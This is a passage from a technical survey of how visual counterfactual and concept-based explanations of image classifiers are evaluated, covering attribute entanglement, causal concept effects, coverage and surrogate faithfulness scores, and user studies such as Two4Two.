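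They also trained 4,260 models, many of them on data with a planted correlation. In 3D Shapes, the computer-drawn scenes that DISSECT used, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. Their entanglement score for that pair of factors was 0.08 with no correlation, 0.13 with a weak one, 0.26 with a stronger one and 0.38 with the strongest. Other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was smaller on two other datasets. Standard measures calculated over all the factors didn't reveal this entanglement, presumably because one entangled pair has little effect on the average.

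When size and angle were strongly correlated, one dimension typically changed them together in the usual combination, and another changed them in the opposite combination. These two dimensions produce different-looking changes, so they could do well on DISSECT's Distinctness score even though each changes both attributes. DiVE penalises edits that resemble one another. It also penalises large changes to the latent code, which favours edits along few dimensions. But if every dimension mixes size and angle, even an edit along one dimension changes both.

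A small amount of extra information greatly reduces entanglement. Träuble and colleagues reduced the strongest entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 with labels for 100 images, and only to 0.15 with 10,000 labels. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even though the pairs preserved the correlation.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that, even with full labels, statistically independent parts of the code can't record correlated attributes. If one part records beards and another records gender, the two parts must be correlated because beards and gender are. The paper proposes requiring independence only among images that share an attribute's value.

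In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) trained an invertible network to translate an autoencoder's code into independent factors. They then took the average difference between the codes of CelebA faces with and without beards as a "beardiness" direction. In three of the four published examples, moving along this direction also changed the person's apparent gender, which they attribute to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the data. The average difference between two groups includes whatever else differs between them, as with ECINN's lipstick edits.

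Their results were cleaner on handwritten digits that they had coloured at random, so that colour and digit were independent. They used pairs of these images to define one factor for the digit and another for its colour. Changing the digit factor strongly affected a digit classifier's predictions, while changing the colour factor hardly did.

Some researchers deliberately let correlated attributes change together. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) trained a network to find the shift in latent code that changes a chosen attribute. Other attributes change as well, and the researchers present this as a sign that the edited faces are realistic. Adding a beard this way, for example, can show how a classifier treats the kind of face that usually has a beard, but not how it responds to the beard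 itself.

### The causal concept effect

To find out how a classifier responds to the beard itself, we would need to add or remove it while leaving everything else in the picture alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average result of doing this as

CaCE(C, f) = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ],

where f is the classifier, I the image and C an attribute that is present (1) or absent (0). The word "do" means that someone sets the attribute by hand. Denton and colleagues' score sensitivity has a similar form, but it uses a step along a generator's direction, which may change other attributes too.

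A simpler estimate compares the classifier's average output on images that already have the attribute with its average output on images that don't. Goyal and colleagues show that this can mislead, using pictures of a single bar in which the class is the bar's orientation and the attribute is its colour. In one version, 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars were red. The trained classifier ignored colour, so the true effect of colour was 0. If there are as many horizontal bars as vertical ones, 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. Even a perfect classifier of orientation would therefore give "horizontal" an average score 0.2 higher for red bars than for green ones. The measured difference was 0.21.

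The table compares this difference with three other estimates. "New images" are pairs that a VAE generates from scratch with the attribute as an input, and "edited images" are existing images that the same VAE encoded and then decoded with the attribute switched. TCAV is an earlier method based on directions inside the classifier. Its score is not a change in probability, so only its pattern is comparable. In the room photographs, the attribute is an object pasted into pictures of bathrooms and showers.

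| Images | Attribute present in each class | True effect | New images | Edited images | Difference in averages | TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
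| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The difference in averages was too high every time. The estimate from new images was close to the true effect, which is good evidence that a generator can be used to measure causal effects when the attribute is one of its inputs. But most visual explanations edit an existing image, and the estimate from edited images was much less reliable. It was only about half the true effect when the correlation was strongest, and close to zero in one set of bars. Perhaps the encoder had also stored the bar's colour in the rest of the code, so switching the colour input didn't fully recolour the bar.

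Goyal and colleagues knew the true effects of the bars and objects because they could recolour the bars and paste the objects themselves. For blond hair in CelebA, they had to use another generator's edits as the reference. They tested a gender classifier trained on data in which 99% of women and 1% of men were blond. The estimated effect of blond hair was 0.52 with the reference edits and 0.51 with their own. The agreement is encouraging, but both generators might have changed the same features besides hair colour.

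They acknowledge that a VAE can itself confuse attributes, for example by drawing cars when asked for bicycles, and suggest two checks. Changing the class should have a large effect on the output, and changing a meaningless attribute added at random should have almost none. Their VAE passed both checks on coloured digits. Neither check would detect a generator that changes gender along with beards, because the meaningless attribute is unrelated to everything else.

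### Separating directions after training

An auditor who already has a set of entangled directions may be able to separate them without retraining any network. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, do this for concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal features fitted from labelled images. When they fitted each CelebA attribute separately, attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "moustache", had similar directions. They therefore fit all the directions at once and minimise

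L = L_CAV + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV measures how well each direction matches its labels. Each row of C is one direction, so CCᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of directions. The second term is zero when all the directions are perpendicular, and α sets that term's weight.

In published examples, moving faces along the original "necktie" direction in a diffusion autoencoder also added moustaches and glasses. The adjusted direction added a necktie and changed everything else much less. After adjustment, the directions were almost perfectly perpendicular and separated labelled images almost as well overall, though they did worse on some attributes, such as "young". When α was too large, the directions stopped matching their labels.

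They also planted a shortcut by putting a timestamp on 40% of blond faces and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box more often to images with the timestamp. They then tried to stop the classifier from using the timestamp by subtracting the timestamp's direction from the classifier's internal features. Subtracting the original direction also removed other information, so accuracy on clean images dropped sharply. With the adjusted direction, the classifier did well both on clean images and on images that all had a timestamp.

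This is better evidence than the necktie pictures, which the researchers judged only by eye. But perpendicular directions can still mix attributes. In the earlier example, u and v are perpendicular, and each mixes size with angle. The labels have to rule out such mixtures, which they do less well when few images show one attribute without the other.

### Counting the attributes that changed

Another approach is to ignore the latent code and count what changed in the finished picture. The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) uses a detector, a separate network that predicts all 40 CelebA attributes. For N pairs of an original image x and its counterfactual x̃,

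MNAC = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₐ 1[ Oₐ(x̃ᵢ) ≠ Oₐ(xᵢ) ],

where Oₐ is the detector's yes-or-no answer for attribute a, usually with a threshold of 0.5. An edit that changes one attribute should score 1.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced DiME in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. They report that its edits to change a smile classifier's decision altered 3.72 attributes on average, compared with 4.63 for a version of DiVE. Some of the changes to attributes other than smiling may still be part of a smile, since CelebA has separate labels for high cheekbones and a slightly open mouth.

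The count is crude because it includes only changes that cross the threshold. Suppose an edit raises the detector's probability for "smiling" from 0.2 to 0.9, for "high cheekbones" from 0.48 to 0.52, and for "male" from 0.05 to 0.45. The count is 2, which includes the trivial change in cheekbones but not the large change in apparent gender.

More seriously, the detector learns from the same correlated photographs as the classifier and often the generator. Jeanneret and colleagues argue that MNAC wrongly assumes CelebA's attributes are not entangled, and that it gives a false sense of having evaluated counterfactuals correctly. They propose Correlation Difference, which assesses whether a method reveals subtle correlations that the classifier has learned. Researchers haven't settled on a replacement, and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025)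 presents MNAC as fixing the limitations of Correlation Difference.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher show in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* that a detector can be badly wrong. They trained one on photographs of birds labelled with attributes such as the colour, length and shape of the bill. In one example, the detector still predicted these bill attributes with high confidence after they removed the bill from the photograph, and still predicted two of them with high confidence when the bird's whole head was missing.

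They then trained detectors on computer-drawn scenes, varying how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat facets) appeared together. On test scenes where the two shapes appeared independently, accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation in training reached about 0.9. With less training data, it fell at weaker correlations. When the shapes had always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus but only 43.1% for the icosphere. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the torus and used it to predict both shapes.

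With such a detector, an edit that added only a torus would count as two changes, and an edit that added only an icosphere might count as none. The test would therefore penalize some clean edits and might miss some unwanted changes. The sparsity score in the SCE tests can fail in the same way when it uses predicted CelebA attributes.

A low count of changed attributes doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, even if the attribute detector is perfect. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that a high count may reflect correlations the classifier has learned rather than a fault in the explanation method. If a smile classifier uses both the mouth and make-up, a counterfactual that changes both may be more faithful than one that changes only the mouth.

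Before trusting a count, an auditor can compare the detector's accuracy on images that have both or neither of two attributes with its accuracy on images that have only one. Heidemann and colleagues found the largest differences for the most strongly correlated bird attributes. They also got promising early results from training a separate detector for each attribute and giving extra weight to images with only one of the pair. Both the comparison and the training need images with only one of the two attributes, which are scarcest when the correlation is strong. In a collection of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 attribute pairs had enough suitable test images for the comparison.

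## Tests of whether the dimensions account for the whole decision

A dimension can change a single attribute that the classifier uses and still account for very little of what the classifier does. Suppose a smile classifier's logit is (mouth) + 3 × (name tag), where the two attributes vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The explanation is a single traversal that changes only the mouth. Moving the mouth three units towards the decision boundary flips the prediction for about 66% of faces. But someone who knew only the shape of each person's mouth could predict the classifier's answer for only 60% of unedited faces, compared with 50% by guessing.

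Flip rates measure whether changing a few dimensions can change the classifier's answer. *Explaining in Style* calls its top-ten flip rates a measure of "sufficiency", but attributes that can change an answer may not be enough to predict it, as coverage requires.

Most measures of coverage were developed for concept vectors (directions in the classifier's own features) and need adapting for a generator's latent dimensions.

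### Predicting the class from a few concepts

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score called completeness. They record how strongly each concept appears in each part of an image, train a small network to rebuild the layer's features from those values alone, and pass the result through the rest of the classifier. With A for accuracy on the true labels,

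completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_classifier − A_chance).

If the classifier is right on 80% of images, guessing on 10% and the rebuilt version on 59%, completeness is 0.7.

Their illustration is a classifier that answers "yes" when an odd number of attributes is present. If each attribute appears independently in half the images, knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict the answer, so any set that leaves one out has a completeness of 0. Yet changing any one attribute reverses the answer, so each dimension would have a flip rate of 100%.

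### The completeness relation

Yeh and colleagues' score depends on how well the small network happens to train. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, avoid this by working in the last layer of features, where the classifier computes the logit as a weighted sum, w·φ + b. MCD groups similar feature vectors and treats each concept as a subspace spanned by several directions. Any feature vector φ then splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a remainder φ⊥ that no concept covers:

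w·φ = w·φ₁ + w·φ₂ + … + w·φₙ + w·φ⊥.

Each term is one concept's contribution, and the terms plus the constant b add up to the logit. Vielhaben and colleagues call this a completeness relation. For one photograph of a police van, the two largest contributions came from concepts that resembled windows and livery, while the remainder, mostly background, lowered the logit.

The sum is exact however poor the concepts are, because the remainder absorbs whatever they miss. Coverage therefore needs a separate score,

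η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²,

where w⊥ is the part of the class's weight vector that lies outside all the concepts. If w has length 5 and w⊥ has length 3, η is 0.64. This score uses only the weights, so it takes no account of how much the features vary between images. A missing direction costs the same whether images differ greatly along it or hardly at all.

On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach η = 0.5, while an earlier method that used single perpendicular directions needed 146.7. Comparing concept counts somewhat favors MCD, because its concepts had an average of 44.2 dimensions each. In total, it used about 212 dimensions per class, more than the earlier method. A concept with 44 dimensions is also much harder to show in a traversal than a single direction.

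The number of concepts needed varies between classifiers. Five concepts gave an η of 0.89 for one ResNet-50 but 0.49 for another that was trained differently. Even 30 concepts gave a lower η for the second network than three gave for the first. An auditor therefore can't assume that the five or ten dimensions that sufficed for one classifier will suffice for another.

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues kept the relation but built the concepts from image segments that follow the outlines of objects. Participants in a user study found the concepts from this version, HU-MCD, easier to recognise. The method also found human hands among the concepts for a species of frog, which suggests that the classifier uses a shortcut. In the paper's illustration of the method, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66, which leaves about a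 third of the squared weight unexplained.

### A simple model that sees only the explanation

Vielhaben and colleagues read coverage off the classifier's weights. A more general approach gives the explanation to a second, simpler model, called a surrogate, and checks whether it can reproduce the classifier's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper, define faithfulness this way. With f for the classifier, e(x) for the explanation of image x, s for the surrogate and d for a distance, they measure

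∫ d( f(x), s(e(x)) ) dx,

which they estimate by averaging over test images. A perfectly faithful explanation scores 0.

The result depends on the choice of s and d. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation that a viewer has to do mentally. Theirs, called SURF, predicts the logit for class c as

ŷ_c = Σₖ α_ck · p_ck(x),

plus the classifier's constant b. Here p_ck(x) is how strongly concept k appears in the image, and α_ck is the importance that the explanation assigns to it. If "wheel" has a value of 2 and an importance of 1.5, and "window" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0.5, the predicted logit for "car" is 3.5 plus the constant. The surrogate has nothing to learn, so it can't compensate for a bad explanation.

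The tests use two distances between the classifier's outputs and the surrogate's. One is the average absolute error in the logits over all classes. The other is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, ½ Σ_c |p_c − p̂_c|. If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, this error is 0.2. Logit errors are hard to compare between networks, and averaging them gives the predicted class little weight. Probability errors have a fixed scale but can be small even when the surrogate is wrong about unlikely classes.

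These choices address two criticisms of earlier measures. Some counted errors only for the predicted or correct class, so an explanation could get every other class wrong without penalty. Their surrogates also ignored concept importance, even though the explanations showed it to users.

### Testing the measures

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew. The first was exact: it was the classifier's own final layer, with one concept vector per class. The second kept those vectors but used random importances, and the third used random vectors and random importances. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The table gives the probability error, which should rise from left to right.

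| Surrogate | Exact | Random importances | Everything random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeh and colleagues' network, trained on probabilities | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| The same network, trained on logits | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| ICE, which rebuilds the features without training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF ranks the three correctly. The first row is the most worrying, because a trained network with about a million parameters did far better with meaningless concepts than with exact ones, picking the classifier's top class for 97.6% of images from random vectors. A flexible surrogate can evidently extract the answer from almost any set of numbers, so a good score from one reveals little about the concepts.

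With random importances, SURF still chose the classifier's top class 97.5% of the time, which Kumar and Ahuja take as a reason not to rely on the top class. The logit for the correct class was off by 83% on average, but the random importances all lay between 0 and 1, so most of them were probably just too small. An explanation that ranked the concepts correctly but got the scale wrong would also have a large logit error.

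### How existing methods rank

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods on the same classifier, allowing each an average of five concepts per class. The last row repeats the random explanation for comparison.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
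| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP (Yeh and colleagues) | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Everything random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Four of the seven had a larger logit error than the random explanation. ICE gave the right class almost every time, so it would have scored nearly as well as the sparse autoencoder on a measure based on the top class.

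Kumar and Ahuja attribute the poor results partly to fitting concepts to one class at a time. Concepts learned from pictures of cars describe a picture of a dog poorly, so they also predict its "car" logit poorly. As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, while ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved little or got worse.

I trust the low scores less than the high ones. SURF multiplies each concept by its importance, which makes sense only if importances are in the units of the logit. CRAFT's importances measure sensitivity and ICE's are TCAV scores, and neither was designed to be a multiplier. According to its supplement, *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* set MCD's importances itself, using the classifier's own weights, and set MCD's remainder to zero because a viewer can't interpret it. Setting the remainder to zero is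 right for measuring coverage, but using the classifier's weights gave MCD an advantage.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the classifier. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest errors on two other object classifiers, but MCD had a lower logit error for CelebA attribute prediction (2.83 against 3.16).

In *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) searched directly for the concepts that minimise this kind of error, and cut it by at least 30% compared with the best earlier method. Giving the surrogate information about where in the image the classifier expects each concept also reduced the error of every existing method they tried. Their own method's low error is to be expected because it was trained to minimise that error, but its concepts also performed well on images from outside the training domain.

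### Contributions inside the forward pass

SURF and MCD both rely on the last step of the classifier being linear, and neither applies directly to earlier layers. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, published in October 2025, remove this restriction by changing the classifier. Their network uses B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. For any one image, a stack of such layers therefore acts as a single matrix. The researchers insert a sparse autoencoder partway through the network, and the later layers receive only what it rebuilds from its concepts. The logit for class c is then exactly

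logit_c = Σₖ Σ_positions W̃(U)·U,

where U holds the strength of each concept at each position in the image and W̃(U) holds the matching weights for that image. The inner sum is concept k's contribution. In one example, an early concept for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

In FaCT, the later layers receive only the concepts, so there is no remainder. Accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percentage points lower than that of the same network without the autoencoder. Like VAE-CE, however, FaCT explains only a classifier built this way.

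Even if the contributions sum exactly to the logit, removing a concept may lower the logit by more or less than its contribution. The weights depend on all the concepts, so removing one changes the weights on the rest. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also deleted concepts in order of importance, on eight images from each of 50 classes. The logit and the accuracy fell faster when they ranked concepts by FaCT's contributions than by gradients or Sobol indices, which estimate each concept's share of the variation in the output. The comparison with Sobol indices was a little unfair because the researchers used a much coarser estimate than CRAFT does. With up to 16,384 concepts, even a coarse estimate took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

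In the earlier layers, deleting a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every image, and the researchers suspect these encode the average features. Such a concept can contribute much of a logit without helping a viewer understand why one image differs from another. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the sharp collapse disappeared, but FaCT's ordering still did best.

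Kumar and Ahuja distrust deletion tests in general because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the altered features may be unlike any the network has seen. Deletion and surrogate tests can also give different results. Grobrügge and colleagues found HU-MCD more faithful than MCD when they deleted and inserted concepts, but in the surrogate test HU-MCD does better only with few concepts, and MCD does better with many.

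### What carries over to a generator

The surrogate definition applies to latent dimensions without change because it requires only an explanation, a classifier and a distance. Researchers can also still use all classes, compare the explanation with random ones, and add dimensions one at a time to see when the error stops falling.

The exact sums don't apply to a generator's latent dimensions, because a latent value affects the logit through two deep networks, the generator and the classifier, so there is no weight vector to split into covered and uncovered parts. FaCT's formula would apply only if both networks consisted of B-cos layers. VAE-CE is an exception because it has a linear layer. For other methods, a linear surrogate can fail either because a dimension is missing or because the logit depends nonlinearly on the latent values.

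Decoding adds an error that concept vectors don't have. Let E be the encoder, G the generator and ŷ the surrogate's prediction. Then

f(x) − ŷ = [ f(x) − f(G(E(x))) ] + [ f(G(E(x))) − ŷ ].

The first bracket is the decoding error, and the second is the surrogate's error on the copy. If the classifier gives a photograph a logit of 2.0 and gives the generator's copy 1.4, and the surrogate predicts 1.1, the total error is 0.9, with 0.6 from decoding and 0.3 from the surrogate. In the StylEx retina experiment, where the ordinary generator drew only healthy eyes, a surrogate could have predicted the class of every copy correctly and still missed every case of disease.

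Some earlier work fits surrogates to latent codes. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) generates images from an autoencoder's latent space, labels them with the classifier and fits a decision tree to their codes. *SurroCBM* (2023) trains its surrogate on extra generated images, aiming for closer agreement with the classifier. It lets the user choose the concepts related to the classifier and draws the unrelated ones at random. Training on generated images reduces only the second bracket, so agreement also has to be checked on real photographs.

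Low error in a surrogate wouldn't show which visible attribute the classifier uses. In the sceptics' name-tag example, one dimension mixes smile and tag, so a surrogate could predict the logit well from that dimension whichever of the two the classifier responds to.

### Scoring a set of traversals

For a classifier with one logit, an auditor could compute a coverage score as follows:

1. On one set of images, move along each displayed dimension and record the average change in the logit at every step. This gives a curve aₖ for each dimension, measured from its average value.
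2. Encode a second set of real photographs that played no part in choosing the dimensions.
3. Predict each photograph's logit as ŷ = b + Σₖ aₖ(zₖ), where b is the average logit and zₖ is the photograph's value on dimension k.
4. Calculate the average absolute error against the logits of the real photographs, and separately against those of the generator's copies.
5. Repeat with no dimensions at all, so that every prediction is b, and with the same number of random directions.

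Coverage is then 1 minus the ratio of the error with the displayed dimensions to the error with none. Using measured curves instead of straight lines avoids penalising a dimension because its effect levels off. The prediction adds the effects of the dimensions, so it would fail on a classifier that responds to combinations, like the one that checks whether the number of attributes is odd. That seems fair, since someone who watched each traversal separately couldn't work out that rule either. When dimensions are correlated, the sum may count a shared effect twice, and the score can fall below zero.

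For the mouth and the name tag, the average error is about 2.52 with no dimensions and falls to 2.39 with the mouth dimension. Coverage is therefore 5%, although traversing that dimension can flip two-thirds of the predictions.

An auditor could test DiDAE with little extra work, because it already includes a linear model that imitates the classifier. The auditor could set the weights of every direction the explanation doesn't show to zero, then measure how much less closely the linear model matches the classifier.

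## Studies of what people learn from the explanations

A surrogate can show that a set of dimensions holds enough information to predict the classifier's output, but not that a person would extract that information. People look at pictures rather than latent values, so they may miss a faint change, notice one that doesn't matter, or give the right change the wrong name.

Researchers have asked people to recognise or name the attribute shown, predict the classifier's output, or work out which attributes the classifier relies on. The last two tasks can test whether an explanation is faithful, as long as the researchers know the correct answer. Recognising or naming an attribute can't, because someone can do it correctly even when the classifier ignores that attribute.

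### Recognising and naming the change

*Explaining in Style* reports two such studies. In the first, participants saw four short animations. The two on the left showed the same attribute changing in different images. One of the two on the right showed that attribute again, and the other showed a different one. Participants had to pick the match, so guessing would be right half the time.

The table shows the share of correct answers for StylEx's top six attributes and for six chosen by the older method of comparing labelled groups. It also shows the flip rates for each method's top ten attributes.

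| Classifier | Correct matches, older method | Correct matches, StylEx | Flip rate, older method | Flip rate, StylEx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived gender | 0.78 | 0.96 | 14.3% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 0.85 | 0.98 | 16.9% | 93.9% |
| Leaves, sick or healthy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 14.6% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.0% | 25.0% |

People could clearly recognise StylEx's attributes. But on images of leaves they recognised the older method's attributes just as well, although changing those attributes rarely changed the classifier's answer. Recognising an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it.

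Like DISSECT's Distinctness score, a high matching score also doesn't show that each animation changes only one thing.

In the second study, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the perceived-age classifier. The descriptions shared a word for all but one of StylEx's attributes, compared with fewer than half of the older method's. This is good evidence that people see the same thing. But participants were asked for only the most prominent change, so the task could miss a second one, as in the sceptics' name-tag example, where everyone would write "smile" and agree perfectly.

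Two studies from 2025 also tested how easily people could understand an explanation. Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to. They chose correctly 70.2% of the time with HU-MCD's concepts, 42.9% with those of ACE (an earlier method based on image segments) and 31.2% with MCD's. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that, which slightly raises all three figures. Participants called about half of MCD's concepts recognisable, but the concepts for any one class looked so alike that people confused them. Yet MCD had the third-lowest error of the seven methods in Kumar and Ahuja's main surrogate test, so an explanation can be relatively faithful and still be hard for people to use.

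For FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate the interpretability of concepts on a five-point scale, but did not ask them about the classifier's decisions. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts well above the individual channels of a similar network. Early-layer concepts scored about half a point higher when shown with a map of the pixels that activated them, but the published comparison covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the map. Some of the gain may not come from the map, because concepts picked for their low scores tend to score higher on a second rating anyway.

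### Predicting the classifier's answer

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, asked 118 people to predict the answers of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Only eight of them had any experience in health care. The counterfactuals came from a CycleGAN, a generator that translates images of one class into another. After Mertes and colleagues added the classifier's output to the generator's training, 94.7% of its counterfactuals changed the classifier's prediction, up from 37.8%. The generator makes one overall change to each X-ray and has no separate dimensions.

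Each participant saw 12 X-rays with one type of explanation, either counterfactuals or heatmaps from one of two established methods, LIME and LRP. A slider blended the original X-ray into the counterfactual or the heatmap. Participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's, and then saw its actual diagnosis. The researchers chose X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Someone who diagnosed every patient correctly and predicted the same diagnosis from the classifier would have scored only 50% on those predictions.

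People who saw counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers about 1.5 standard deviations better than people who saw either of the two heatmap methods. That is a very large difference for a study of this kind.

However, the slider could give away the classifier's answer. A counterfactual belongs to the opposite class, so if the lungs became cloudier as the slider moved, the classifier must have called the original healthy. Participants only needed to know that pneumonia looks cloudy. The heatmaps didn't give this clue, because they showed which regions were important but not how to change them. A fairer test would ask participants to predict the classifier's answers for new X-rays without explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that used this kind of test with an app that gave advice about drink-driving.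 Participants first saw the app's decisions and then predicted its answers for unseen cases, and counterfactuals improved their predictions.

Mertes and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the classifier paid attention to. An answer received the full score if it mentioned cloudiness for pneumonia or clear lungs for health. The group with counterfactuals again did better than both other groups. But the researchers based the scoring on the training labels, "lung opacity" and "normal", and did not measure what the classifier had learned. If the classifier had partly relied on a tube or a hospital's mark in the image, a participant who noticed this and wrote nothing else would have scored zero.

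### Block animals with a known answer

To grade such answers correctly, researchers have to measure how strongly the classifier responds to each attribute. The progressive exaggeration study of a biased smile classifier also lacked this measurement.

Sixt and colleagues solved this problem with their Two4Two dataset. A program draws two kinds of animal, called Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always stretches outwards. The other pair points inwards on Peeky and outwards on Stretchy.

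The position of these legs runs from 0 to 1. Below 0.48 the animal is always a Peeky, above 0.52 it is always a Stretchy, and in between it is equally likely to be either. In this ambiguous range, Peekies are more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so a classifier gains by using colour. Outside this range, Peekies tend to have cubic blocks and Stretchies rounded ones, but block shape is random within it, where extra information would help. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the class.

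Sixt and colleagues then trained the invertible network described earlier as the classifier and tested it on pairs of drawings that differed in only one attribute.

| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
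| Rotation to the side | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

R² is the share of the variation in the logit change that a straight line can predict from the change in the attribute. It helps distinguish shape from bending, which have almost the same flip rates. Making the blocks rounder tends to move the logit towards Stretchy, while bending the animal moves it either way. Sixt and colleagues therefore counted leg position, colour and shape as relevant, and background and bending as irrelevant.

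That is a sensible answer key for finding biases, but it simplifies the classifier's behaviour. Rotating or bending an animal sometimes flips the prediction, so a participant who called posture relevant wasn't entirely wrong. R² would also miss a consistent but nonlinear effect, for example if bending the animal in either direction made the classifier favour Peeky.

### What the participants saw

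Sixt and colleagues compared three explanations, each made of 50 images:

- **Counterfactual series.** Each row showed one animal changing as the network moved its features along the classifier's weight vector. Sixt and colleagues call these interpolations.
- **Sorted grid.** Five columns of ordinary images ran from "very certain" Peekies to "very certain" Stretchies, according to the logit. This needed no explanation method at all.
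- **Concepts.** Each row showed five images with highlighted regions that activated the same automatically discovered concept.

A first study checked that the grid left room for improvement. Of the 43 participants whose answers the researchers kept, 86% identified leg position as relevant, but only 49% identified colour.

For the main study, Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online and randomly assigned each to one of the three explanations. Participants held academic degrees but needed no knowledge of machine learning. They watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system, earning a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses, statistical tests and main rules for excluding participants before collecting any data. They expected participants to do best with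 the counterfactual series, next best with the grid and worst with the concepts.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 192 people they kept.

| Attribute and correct answer | Counterfactual series (62 people) | Sorted grid (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position, relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour, relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
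| Block shape, relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background, irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture, irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| Overall | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

People did not do significantly better overall with counterfactual series than with the grid (p = 0.44). A study of this size might miss a small advantage, but a large one should have had a good chance of appearing, because the generator exactly inverts the classifier.

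People who saw the concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. More than 80% of them thought the background was relevant. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. Even a perfect highlight couldn't distinguish an animal's colour from the shape of its blocks, because both are in the same place.

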